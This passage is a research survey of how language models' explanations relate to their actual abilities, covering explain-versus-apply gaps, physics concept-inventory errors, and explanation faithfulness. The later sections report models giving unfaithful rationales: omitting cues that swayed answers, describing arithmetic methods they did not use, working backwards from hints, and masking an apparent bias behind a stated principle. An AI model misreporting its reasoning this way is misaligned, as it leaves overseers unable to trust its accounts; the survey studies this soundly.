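Mancoridis and colleagues had to prepare hundreds of examples and recruit experts. A cheaper approach is to draw the questions from the model's own explanations. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025), in *EXPLAIN-QUERY-TEST*, tried this on five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and o1-preview:

1. The model writes a detailed explanation of a concept.
2. It turns the explanation into multiple-choice questions with answers.
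3. It answers the questions without seeing the explanation.

The researchers took 20 concepts from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each concept had 20 questions, counting the original wording and three paraphrases of each. Accuracy on these questions had a correlation of 0.361 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but one set of scores accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other. This weakly supports the researchers' suggestion that the method could rank models without a separate test.

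The models also tended to lose the most accuracy in subjects where they had done well on MMLU-Pro, such as biology and psychology. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro think the high scores there may have hidden a lack of deeper understanding. But when two sets of scores are only loosely related, the highest scores in one will usually be closer to average in the other, so this pattern would probably appear even if the models understood biology as well as they understood law.

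The method's main weakness is that the model writes its own answer key. A model that believes haikus have 5, 8 and 5 syllables can explain this, put it in the key, choose it in the test and get full marks. The method can detect only disagreements between the key and the later answer, and a disagreement may mean that the key was wrong.

There are good reasons to doubt the answer keys. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models judge individual answers with how well they write the standard for judging them. Models that were fairly good at telling whether a piece of code was correct wrote sets of tests that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct solutions, often because the models invented requirements. When models listed acceptable answers, their most common mistake was to leave some out. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro's questions could have several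 correct options, so a key that omitted one would have marked a correct answer wrong.

The paraphrases help somewhat in interpreting the errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.97 for consistency, on a scale where a question scores 1 if all four wordings get the same answer and 0.75 if they get two different answers. It therefore answered at least 88% of the questions the same way in all four wordings. Most of its disagreements with the key can't have come from the wording, so they were probably stable differences between what it wrote with the explanation in view and what it answered without it. Someone who knows the subject would still have to decide which was right.

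### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß reported an even larger gap between knowing a concept and using it in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026). Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel and how this affects what they do. One of their tests, SimpleToM, consists of two-sentence stories in which a character is unaware of something important. For example, a shopper might pick up a sealed packet of food that has gone off. The model has to decide whether the shopper knows the food has gone off, what she will do next, and whether her action is reasonable. Each question has two possible answers.

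Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about what the characters knew, but only 27.5% of the other two kinds of question, where random guessing would have given 50%. GPT-oss-20B did even worse on whether an action was reasonable, getting 3.1% correct. Such low scores mean that the models usually chose the same kind of wrong answer. Saxena and colleagues noticed that in some of the remaining errors, the models relied on what they knew about the situation and ignored the character's more limited information. A model doing this would say that the shopper doesn't know the food is bad, then predict that she puts the packet back.

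The researchers then tested whether the models lacked the ability to make these predictions or had it but failed to use it. Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. Combining the reminder with a little extra training on a similar question and its answer raised it to 69.7%. When Llama was shown the answered question as an example, without any training, it predicted behaviour correctly 66.0% of the time, but its accuracy at judging whether actions were reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

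Saxena and colleagues take these gains as partial support for the idea that models have abilities they don't use under ordinary conditions. They also caution that the gains can't show whether the models already had the knowledge, since an answered example supplies new information. The reminder is better evidence that Llama had it, because it mainly repeats what Llama could already work out. Either way, Llama had a gap, because it could state what the shopper knew but not use it without help. Such a gap may call for a better prompt rather than more training.

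The split was much smaller on other tests. On OpenToM, which has longer stories with several characters, models scored between 0.8 points lower and 8.5 points higher at identifying mental states than at using them. On DynToM, which follows changes in characters' mental states over time, Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.3 points higher at using mental states than at identifying them. Models can also perform poorly when the split is small. Even with a table of the correct mental states, GPT-oss answered only 14.5% of DynToM questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among seven or eight options.

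All three models were small (7 to 20 billion parameters), but *ToMAS* (2026) cites evidence that larger models have the problem too. In the cited work, leading models could report what a partner believed but scored 0% on hard tests that required using those beliefs to coordinate. *Position* (Riemer et al., 2025) argues that neither skill guarantees the other.

These experiments provide only indirect evidence about explanations. Saying that a particular shopper doesn't know the food is bad uses the concept of belief but doesn't explain what a false belief is or how it affects behaviour. The results suggest that a concept can have several separate uses and that a model may succeed at one but fail at another. If so, a tester who asks for a definition and then poses one applied question has checked only one of those uses.

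### Whether the split is built into the architecture

In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) argues that models explain procedures they can't carry out because of how developers build and train them. When asked which is larger, 9.9 or 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11 and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21. When asked how to compare decimals, the same model described the method correctly, using these two numbers as an example and concluding that 9.90 is larger.

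Zhang's explanation has three parts. First, a model's representation of a token mixes the contexts in which the token appeared in training. The string "9.11" can be a decimal or a software version, and this mixture makes it hard for the network to treat the string only as a number. Second, the feed-forward layers, which have to produce the result of a calculation, can only approximate arithmetic from patterns in the training text. Third, a model learns both descriptions of how to compare decimals and actual comparisons by predicting the next token, and nothing in training connects the two.

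The first two parts would explain why a model gets a sum wrong, but only the third would explain why it can still describe the correct method. Zhang supports the third part partly with two-dimensional plots of activations, in which instructions and calculations appear in separate regions, but acknowledges that such plots may miss important structure.

Zhang predicted in July 2025 that the split between explaining a concept and using it would persist in larger models unless their architecture changed. The paper mainly concerns models that answer without writing out their reasoning. It describes reasoning steps as a workaround rather than a solution, and cites a proof that they greatly increase what these networks can compute. But written steps can also let a description guide the calculation, which is the link the paper says is missing. Once a model has written "line up the decimal points",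 it computes the next token from text that includes that instruction.

No one seems to have repeated the potemkin benchmark on models from 2026, but several related experiments have tested newer models. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) gave models tasks that all required an outside tool, then checked whether they recognised the need for one and whether they used one. The standard version of Qwen3-235B often recognised the need but didn't use a tool. The share of such cases was 42.58 percentage points higher than the share in which it used a tool without recognising the need. For the version trained to reason first, the difference was 1.96 points.

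The answer-key experiments by Chen and colleagues support the same conclusion. They gave models a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", and asked which words fit. The models could restate the rule as working code almost perfectly. But they did much worse when they had to list all the matching words at once than when they judged the words one by one. Larger models did better at both tasks, but the difference remained. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 still showed it when they answered without reasoning. When GPT-5.1 could reason first, its difference fell from 0.259 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

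The strongest models also show smaller differences on less mechanical tasks. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) presented 15 models with 400 situations in which practical constraints limit what people can do. It scored how well the models understood each situation and how well they worked out what people could do in it. All 15 scored higher on understanding. The second score was lower by 28% to 37% in the four weakest models, 12% to 13% in three leading ones, and 5% in GPT-6.1-sol.

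A model can have a smaller gap between explaining a concept and using it, yet still do both poorly. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), models played a game in which firms compete by choosing where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30% of the time but almost never carried one out. Under one set of instructions, GPT-5-mini did each equally often, but only 25.9% of the time.

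The split is therefore less permanent than Zhang predicted, at least where a model can write out its reasoning and has a clear rule to follow. It persists even in recent models when they don't reason, so a tester should let a model reason in the test only if it will be able to reason when people use it. Reasoning also doesn't always help when there is no simple rule. In Chen and colleagues' study, models had to write tests for code from a description and a few examples. Reasoning reduced the difference from 0.274 to 0.096 for Claude Opus 4.8 but didn't help GPT-5.1.

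## Wrong explanations and what kind of error they show

Although a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding, a wrong explanation could still be good evidence of a gap if explanations usually go wrong because of misunderstanding. But a model's rationale, the reasons it gives for a particular answer, can also be wrong because the model misread a diagram, took a word in an unusual sense or made an arithmetic mistake. Much of the evidence on how often this happens comes from physics education researchers, who have given models the concept inventories they use with students.

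### ChatGPT takes a physics test

*Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (Kortemeyer, 2023) tested the January 2023 version of ChatGPT on the Force Concept Inventory, with the diagrams described in words. ChatGPT got 18 of the 30 questions right, about the level of a student who has just grasped the basics of mechanics. Some of its mistakes resembled common misconceptions. For example, several answers implied that an object moves in the direction of the latest force on it, regardless of how it was already moving.

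ChatGPT's working shows a different problem on a question that gives the positions of two blocks every 0.2 seconds and asks whether they ever have the same speed. ChatGPT correctly found that block B always moves at 2 metres per second. It listed block A's speeds as 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, and concluded that the speeds never match. Kortemeyer places the error in this last step, since a block that speeds up from 1.5 to 2.5 metres per second must at some moment be moving at 2. But ChatGPT also made a subtraction error. Block A moves from 0.68 to 1.08 metres in the third interval, which is 0.40 metres, and ChatGPT wrote 0.30. The correct figure would have given a speed of exactly 2 metres per second.

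Wheeler and Scherr (2023) concluded in *ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics* that ChatGPT's answers were consistent with an accurate understanding of the theory, but that it often applied the theory wrongly, with many of the same misconceptions as students. A longer account by Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt, *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*, quotes some of the rationales. For a sliding hockey puck kicked at right angles to its path, ChatGPT added the two speeds as if both motions were in the same direction, a mistake many students also make.

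ChatGPT's error on a question about a rocket is harder to classify. The engine pushes at a right angle to the rocket's original path, and ChatGPT answered that the rocket would travel in a circle at constant speed. Wheeler and colleagues point out that this would be correct for a rocket in orbit, another common exam question. The error may therefore come from answering the wrong question rather than from a gap in physics knowledge.

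Neither study shows that ChatGPT had stable misconceptions. Kortemeyer generally kept the first answer to each question, so we can't tell whether an error would recur. Two of those answers suggested a belief that a pushing object exerts more force than the object it pushes. But in the tests by Wheeler and colleagues, ChatGPT averaged 88% on questions about Newton's third law, which that belief contradicts. These errors also soon became less common. By April 2023, *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (West, 2023) reported a much higher score for the next model.

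### Sorting errors by where they arise

To separate these causes, researchers began coding the rationales. Polverini, Melin and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of ChatGPT on tasks involving physics visual representations*, used a test on electricity and magnetism in which almost every question has a diagram. They took the 14 questions that ChatGPT-4o found hardest, with 30 responses to each, and two people checked every response for three kinds of difficulty:

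- **Visual:** the model described the diagram wrongly. This happened in 32% of the responses.
- **Physics:** it stated a law or rule wrongly. This happened in 14%.
- **Coordination:** it failed to apply the physics to the arrangement in the diagram, even when it had described both correctly. This was the most common difficulty, found in 60% of the responses to 11 of the questions.

The two coders agreed completely on 89% of the responses. Most of the difficulties were not false beliefs about physics, although some were gaps in understanding. For example, one version of the right-hand rule uses the directions of the fingers and thumb to find the direction of a magnetic force. When ChatGPT-4o stated this version, it did so correctly 95% of the time, but it misapplied the rule in 70% of the cases where it had stated it correctly.

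Sometimes a model's explanation supported one answer, but the letter it gave was for another. Marking ChatGPT-4o's responses by their content instead of the letter raised its score from 59.8% to 67.0%. For the older ChatGPT-4, the same change raised the score on one question from 0% to 100%. It lowered the score on another by 40 percentage points, because the model had mostly picked the right letter for that question by mistake.

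Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) adapted this scheme in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*. They coded whether each response described the picture correctly, applied the right physics, and chose an answer that followed from the model's own reasons. Their 21 questions, about how motion looks to different observers, were unpublished at the time, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Three models each answered every question 30 times, giving 1,890 responses. The numbers of wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy on each question.

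| | Average accuracy | Wrong answers out of 630 | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 19 | All visual |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 72 | 64 visual, 8 visual and physics |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 168 | Mostly visual, some physics |
| 267 physics students | 62% | – | – |

At least 83 of the Gemini models' 91 wrong rationales were not signs of a gap in physics. GPT-5.2's errors were more varied. Of its 168 wrong answers, 114 were on four questions with difficult drawings, and most of these were visual errors. Another 29 were on two other questions, and all of these involved bad physics.

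GPT-5.2 was at a disadvantage because it ran with its reasoning mode off, while the Gemini models had theirs on. It wrote out steps because the prompt asked for them, but it couldn't do the longer reasoning it had been trained to do before answering. With reasoning mode on, its accuracy rose to about 85%.

The wrong options in a concept inventory come from students' misconceptions, but a model can choose one for a different reason. GPT-5.2 made mistakes on 11 questions, and its most common wrong answer matched the students' on only four of them. Those four questions account for 18 of its 168 mistakes. The option it chose would therefore have been a poor guide to why it went wrong.

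Tufino and colleagues stress that the codes describe what a model wrote, so they don't show whether a rationale reflects what produced the answer.

### Questions that GPT-5.2 kept getting wrong

A model can make the same mistake repeatedly because of a question's wording rather than a misconception. GPT-5.2 chose the wrong answer 29 times out of 30 on a question about reference frames that 87% of students get right. The original Italian describes a frame as "solidale al corpo", fixed to the body, but the English translation called it "comoving". Some treatments of special relativity use that word in a technical sense, and GPT-5.2 interpreted it that way.

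When the researchers replaced "comoving" with "attached", GPT-5.2 was right 80% of the time. A model without the concept of a frame fixed to a body would not have improved so much when one word changed. The remaining errors may point to some weakness, but with reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was right 93% to 97% of the time on the new wording.

Reasoning made a bigger difference on a question about a fluid on a frictionless slope:

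| Question | Reasoning off | Medium | High | Main error with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid on a frictionless slope | 7% | 60% | 90% | Visual |
| Drone seen from a boat | 0% | 7% | 13% | Visual |
| Pendulum in free fall | 60% | 100% | 100% | Physics |

Switching on reasoning doesn't add anything to a model's parameters, so if GPT-5.2 could answer the question about the fluid 90% of the time with reasoning, it already had most of the knowledge it needed and was failing to use it without reasoning. That failure still matters to anyone who runs the model that way, but the fix is to change a setting rather than teach the model about fluids.

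The drone question shows that a repeated error can be misleading. A drone flies straight across a river at speed *u* while Alice passes in a boat at speed *v*. The task is to say whether Alice sees the drone moving faster or slower than *u*. The two motions are at right angles, so she sees a speed of √(*u*² + *v*²), which is always greater. GPT-5.2 answered all 30 times that one can't tell without knowing the speeds.

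The rationales show that GPT-5.2 misread the drawing as showing the drone flying partly in the direction of the boat. If the angle between their paths is θ, Alice sees a speed of √(*u*² + *v*² − 2*uv* cos θ). When θ is less than 90°, this can be greater or less than *u*, depending on the speeds, so GPT-5.2's answer was right for the drawing as it had read it. The wrong rationale was useful because the answer alone looks like a failure to understand relative motion, and the rationale showed that the physics was sound.

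The pendulum question is the best candidate for a gap in GPT-5.2's understanding of physics. A pendulum on a rigid rod goes into free fall, and an observer falling with it should see the bob move in a circle. GPT-5.2 gave this answer in 18 of 30 responses. In the other 12, its explanation was that the circular motion couldn't continue and the path must be a straight line, and it chose "parabolic motion" as the closest option. Tufino and colleagues call its grasp of this physics "fragile rather than absent". The same question produced both explanations, so the error was not a stable misconception.

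### Right answers with wrong reasons

A model can also reach the right answer by bad reasoning. On another question about a slope, GPT-5.2 argued that the surface of water in a sliding container would tilt more steeply than the slope, which is physically impossible. It then misread the options and picked the correct one. The two Gemini models misdescribed the picture for the frictionless question in 23 and 25 of their 30 responses each, but every answer was right because the misreading affected only one of the wrong options.

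Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, reports that 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three small models had flawed reasoning, depending on the model. The study collected 10,734 step-by-step rationales from the models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, on maths problems, science questions, and questions that require combining several facts. In one example, 15% of 80 is calculated by multiplying by 0.2, and a second mistake then gives the correct answer, 12.

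The figure depends heavily on what counts as flawed. Language models acting as judges gave each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. A rationale counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. The same error can therefore have a different result in a longer rationale:

| Number of steps | Average with one partly flawed step | Average with one wrong step |
|---|---|---|
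| 2 | 0.75 (flawed) | 0.50 (flawed) |
| 4 | 0.88 (sound) | 0.75 (flawed) |
| 5 | 0.90 (sound) | 0.80 (sound) |
| 10 | 0.95 (sound) | 0.90 (sound) |

A ten-step rationale could pass with two wrong steps, although either might undermine the whole argument. Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 before choosing 0.8, but reports the share of flawed rationales only for 0.8, so it is unclear how much the choice affects that share.

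The scoring has a further problem. The paper's supplement describes different judges, who could only answer yes or no when asked whether a supplied text fully supported each step. Under that rule, a true statement would fail if it wasn't in the text, and a small imperfection would count as much as a serious mistake. Both would make the reasoning look worse than it was. The highest rate, 84%, was for one model on the questions that required combining facts, where a model could easily bring in a true fact from outside the text.

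Human marking gives lower rates, at least for stronger models. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), former competitors in mathematics olympiads and national selection contests judged proofs written by models. On problems with a definite final answer, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got similar shares right. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's accuracy by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. When two judges marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, so marking error could explain some of Gemini's drop but not most of o3's.

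Flawed reasoning behind a right answer doesn't necessarily show a gap in understanding either. Advani sorted 1,000 flawed steps by hand. Among those from models asked only to work step by step, 60% were "calculation errors", a category that covers both bad arithmetic and misapplied facts. Bad arithmetic could be a slip, while a misapplied fact may show a gap. But these rationales do reveal problems that can't be seen in the answers, which is why Tufino and colleagues coded every response and not just the wrong ones.

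To find errors in an explanation, a reader has to check its individual steps as well as its general topic. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) had 15 models answer and explain statistics questions, then used a program to identify each explanation's topics from its words. They found no evidence that the topics differed between right and wrong answers. A model can discuss sampling bias, for example, without having understood the question.

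### Checking for a misconception

A misconception is stable and affects different problems, so an error that comes from one should recur when the model answers the same question again or a reworded version of it, and should predict mistakes on new problems.

Recurrence is the easiest to check but the least informative. It can rule out an occasional slip, but the "comoving" and drone questions show that errors from a misunderstood word or a misread picture can also recur almost every time. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, found the same with invented vocabularies that gave ordinary words special meanings. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong, and on 93 of those it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further tries. Giving it the definitions raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%, so most of its errors came from missing information.

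Asking the model to explain the words would not have revealed the problem. When DeepSeek wrote its own definitions and used them, its accuracy was only 71%. Its explanation of a word could be correct in general but wrong for that document, and DeepSeek could not tell this from the question.

A recurring error can even be the tester's fault. McGee and colleagues rechecked the questions that at most one of their 15 models had answered "correctly" and found two mistakes in an exam's answer key.

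Rewording the question deals with some of these cases. It exposed the effect of "comoving", and it can also reveal unstable recall, as when a model knows a fact but gives it only for some phrasings. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) treats such errors as a sign that the model may have the knowledge but not use it reliably. A tester should also remove irrelevant material. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), adding a distracting passage to economics exam questions cut the models' accuracy from 62% to 49%, while the explanations kept their usual form.

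But rewording a question can leave the real cause of an error in place. Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, gave GPT-4o physics inventories in up to 35 languages and found that the same questions tended to be hard in every language. Translation changes the words but not the pictures, so a model that misreads a drawing can misread it in every language. Describing the scene in words would be a better check for the drone question. An ambiguous question may also stay ambiguous when reworded. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) identifies questions on which every model tested chose the same wrong answer across paraphrases, and takes this as a sign that the questions are ambiguous.

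Predicting errors on new problems is the strongest check, because a misread drawing or a faulty answer key affects only one question. GPT-5.2 answered other questions about combining velocities correctly almost every time, which we wouldn't expect if it believed that one can't compare speeds without numbers.

The prediction should specify which wrong answer the model will give, as in the BUGGY research on subtraction, and not just that the model will fail. Suppose each new question has four wrong options. If the model's errors are unrelated to the proposed misconception and spread evenly across those options, the chance that three in a row match the prediction is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. Shuffling the options guards against matches that occur only because the model tends to pick one letter.

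| Cause of the error | Recurs? | Survives rewording? | Predicts errors on new problems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Word taken in another sense | Often | No, if the word changes | Only where the word appears |
| Misread picture | Often | Yes, if the picture stays | Only with similar pictures |
| Ambiguous question or wrong key | Often | Often | No |
| Misconception | Yes | Yes | Yes |

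Researchers have begun to list misconceptions in models, but they don't always test whether each one predicts a particular model's answers to new questions. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) describes 51 "misconception patterns" that recur in the answers of five models. Such a list is a good source of hypotheses, and this test would show which patterns are actual misconceptions.

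Testers also need to know what the model was told to do. Yeltekin found that the largest models made very few mistakes on a set of beginner programming questions, but could answer as if they had a beginner's misconception when asked to. An instruction to play a struggling student could therefore produce errors that pass all three checks.

An error that fails the checks may still come from a gap. A model that lacks a concept will do badly on new problems without making the same mistake each time. One with a fragile grasp of the concept, like GPT-5.2 with the pendulum, will be right on some tries and wrong on others. To tell these gaps from slips, the tester needs more problems on the same concept, with any diagrams described in words and unusual terms defined. If the model still does badly, it probably has a gap, even if no single wrong idea explains its answers.

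## Whether an explanation reflects how the answer was produced

GPT-5.2's rationale for the drone question suggested that the model had misread the drawing. But the model could have reached its answer in some other way and then described the drawing to fit that answer. In that case, a tester who redrew the drawing would be fixing the wrong thing. How useful a rationale is for finding gaps therefore depends partly on its faithfulness, meaning how far it reflects what produced the answer.

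### Faithful, plausible and correct

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how good it seems to people who judge its facts and logic. Readers who know the subject will mostly find correct explanations plausible, but others may find a false one just as convincing. Neither plausibility nor correctness depends on how the model reached its answer.

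Suppose someone asks a model whether a hammer or a feather would land first if an astronaut dropped both on the Moon. The model correctly answers that they would land together, and gives one of these reasons:

| | Sounds plausible | Sounds implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | There is no air to slow the feather. | The Moon pulls harder on the hammer, but the hammer is also harder to speed up. |
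| Wrong | The Moon's gravity is too weak to affect them differently. | Everything weighs the same on the Moon. |

Each reason is faithful if the model used it to reach the answer, and unfaithful if the model instead recalled that an Apollo astronaut once did this. That makes eight combinations. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether a reason is faithful.

The difference matters most when the reason is wrong. A model that reasoned from weak gravity should expect the hammer to land first on an airless planet with stronger gravity, while one that remembered the Apollo experiment and made up the reason afterwards might correctly predict that the hammer and feather land together.

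An explanation can also be faithful but useless to a reader. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model's parameters, which specify exactly how the model produces its answers but which nobody can read as reasons.

### Hidden cues

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Miles Turpin and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to detect unfaithful explanations without looking inside the model. The tester adds a cue that should make no difference, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is X. If the model switches to X and its explanation doesn't mention the remark, the explanation has left out something that affected the answer. Nisbett and Wilson used much the same logic with the shoppers who chose stockings by position but gave other reasons.

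A cue like this could easily mislead someone looking for gaps. A model that follows a wrong suggestion in a physics problem still has to justify its answer, and it may use bad physics to do so. The tester might then record a misconception, even though the model would answer correctly without the suggestion.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests stop working as models improve. According to the researchers' summary, Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore the cues reliably, and Anthropic stopped using the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that ignores the professor's opinion may still explain its other answers unfaithfully, but the test can no longer detect this because the cue has no effect for the model to report.

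### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare an explanation with the model's activations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59 without writing steps. One path through the network estimated the sum, while another worked out its last digit. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

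This looks like a gap in self-knowledge rather than in arithmetic. The answer was right, and the method Claude described is a correct way to add. The activations suggest that Claude did not carry a 1 this time, but they don't show that it can't carry. A tester could check by asking it to add two long numbers and write out every step. People who are quick at mental arithmetic may also take shortcuts and then describe the method they learned at school, and we wouldn't usually conclude that they misunderstand addition.

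The false account could still mislead a teacher about which mistakes to expect. A pupil who uses the school method but forgets to carry will write 85 for 36 + 59, but will get 36 + 53 right because it needs no carrying. A system that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit could write 85 or 105 for the first sum, and could also be wrong by ten on the second.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic mentally. If so, we should expect similar mismatches between explanation and method wherever people have written a lot about a method that models don't use.

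Claude's explanations were faithful for some answers but not for others. When it worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, its activations represented the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead to that answer.

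The researchers also caution that their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so a calculation may have happened even if the method shows no trace of it. Interpreting the results took a few hours of human work, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Predicting the model's next answer

A cheaper approach is to test whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do next. This property is called simulatability. Chen and colleagues measured it as follows:

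1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes related questions, called counterfactuals, whose answers should follow from the explanation.
3. People use the explanation to predict the model's answers, leaving out any question on which it gives no guidance.
4. The researchers put the questions to the model and count how many predictions were right. They call this share the explanation's precision.

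In one of their examples, the question is whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a single pea on it. The model answers no, with the explanation that the hummingbird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The related question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. A dollar bill also weighs about 1 gram, so a reader should predict that the model will answer yes.

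The same method works when the explanation is wrong. In another example, a model says that an Asian black bear can use chopsticks because it is an omnivore and omnivores can use chopsticks. Pigs are omnivores too, so the reader should predict that the model will say pigs can use chopsticks. The wrong explanation works like a malrule, since it predicts a specific mistake on a new question.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on general-knowledge questions with yes-or-no answers. About 80% of the predictions were right. In the version of the paper published in 2024, explanations that people wrote for their own answers had a precision of 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4's explanations on the same questions.

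Some of GPT-4's explanations were sensible but still led readers to predict its other answers incorrectly. GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and don't commonly eat pork, but then said that pork belly was not hard to find there. The stated reason may not have produced the first answer, or it may have done so and GPT-4 failed to apply it to the second question, which would be closer to a potemkin. We can't determine which happened from the failed prediction.

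More plausible explanations did not lead to better predictions. The correlation between plausibility and precision was only 0.012. Unreliable ratings alone can't explain this weak result, because different people's plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.388 with one another. A tester who keeps the explanations that sound best is therefore not selecting the ones that best predict the model's behaviour.

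Mayne and colleagues point out a weakness in the hummingbird example. To predict the answer about the dollar bill, the reader needs to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. If the prediction fails, the model may simply have the weight wrong. Chen and colleagues had told people to fill such gaps with their own knowledge, because checking the model's beliefs for every question would take too long. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, suggest that simulatability may be better suited to tasks that depend on skills than to those that depend on knowledge.

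### How much an explanation adds

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would have predicted the answers anyway. Mayne and colleagues therefore had predictors make each prediction twice, first from the model's original answer alone and then with its explanation as well. They call their measure normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

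If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. A rise from 90% to 99% also removes 9 points, but the gain is 0.90 because there were only 10 points of error to remove. If accuracy falls from 70% to 64%, the gain is −0.20 because the explanations introduced more errors than they corrected.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Each question had two possible answers. One set asked whether a patient had heart disease, given details such as age, cholesterol and type of chest pain. Other sets asked whether an employee would leave a company, or which group of people a car should hit in an unavoidable accident. The two cases in a pair usually differed in at most two details. Five language models acted as predictors.

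Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. The gain averaged 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend by size among the commercial models.

Some of the remaining errors came from the model's inconsistency, not from unfaithful explanations. A model that answers the same question differently on different tries can't be fully predictable. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8%. The explanations achieved 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

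About 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the model's next answer wrong after reading them. The rate was highest, 15.1%, for the smallest Qwen model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Both choices killed the men, which fits a preference for sparing women better than the stated principle.

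Hiding biases in explanations, as the model may have done in this example, was not the general pattern. In the questions about people's incomes, changes to education or occupation were associated with more misleading explanations, while changes to race, sex or age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues think models mostly had trouble describing how they used the details most relevant to the task.

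### Explanations written by other models

Explanations might improve predictions simply by giving the predictor useful information about the task. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

| Family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
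| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations were better than those from other models, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, although they note that models may also have learned facts about themselves during training.

The table also shows that other models' explanations provided about 88% to 95% of the gain. So most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply, such as which symptoms usually matter in heart disease. A large gain shows that an explanation helps with prediction, but only a small part of the gain shows that the model was reporting something about itself.

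In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar pattern with questions about short passages of text. Reading a model's chain of thought raised the share of exactly right predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while reading explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4 points. But when the predictor used Llama's chain of thought to predict other models' answers, it still gained an average of 18 points, compared with 24 for Llama itself. One chain of thought included the fact that the passage didn't mention the office that the next question was about, which would help someone predict any competent model's answer.

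### Whether people benefit

The predictors in these experiments were language models, and people may benefit less. In an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people tried to predict GPT-4's answers. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. By the formula above, the gain was about 0.05. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

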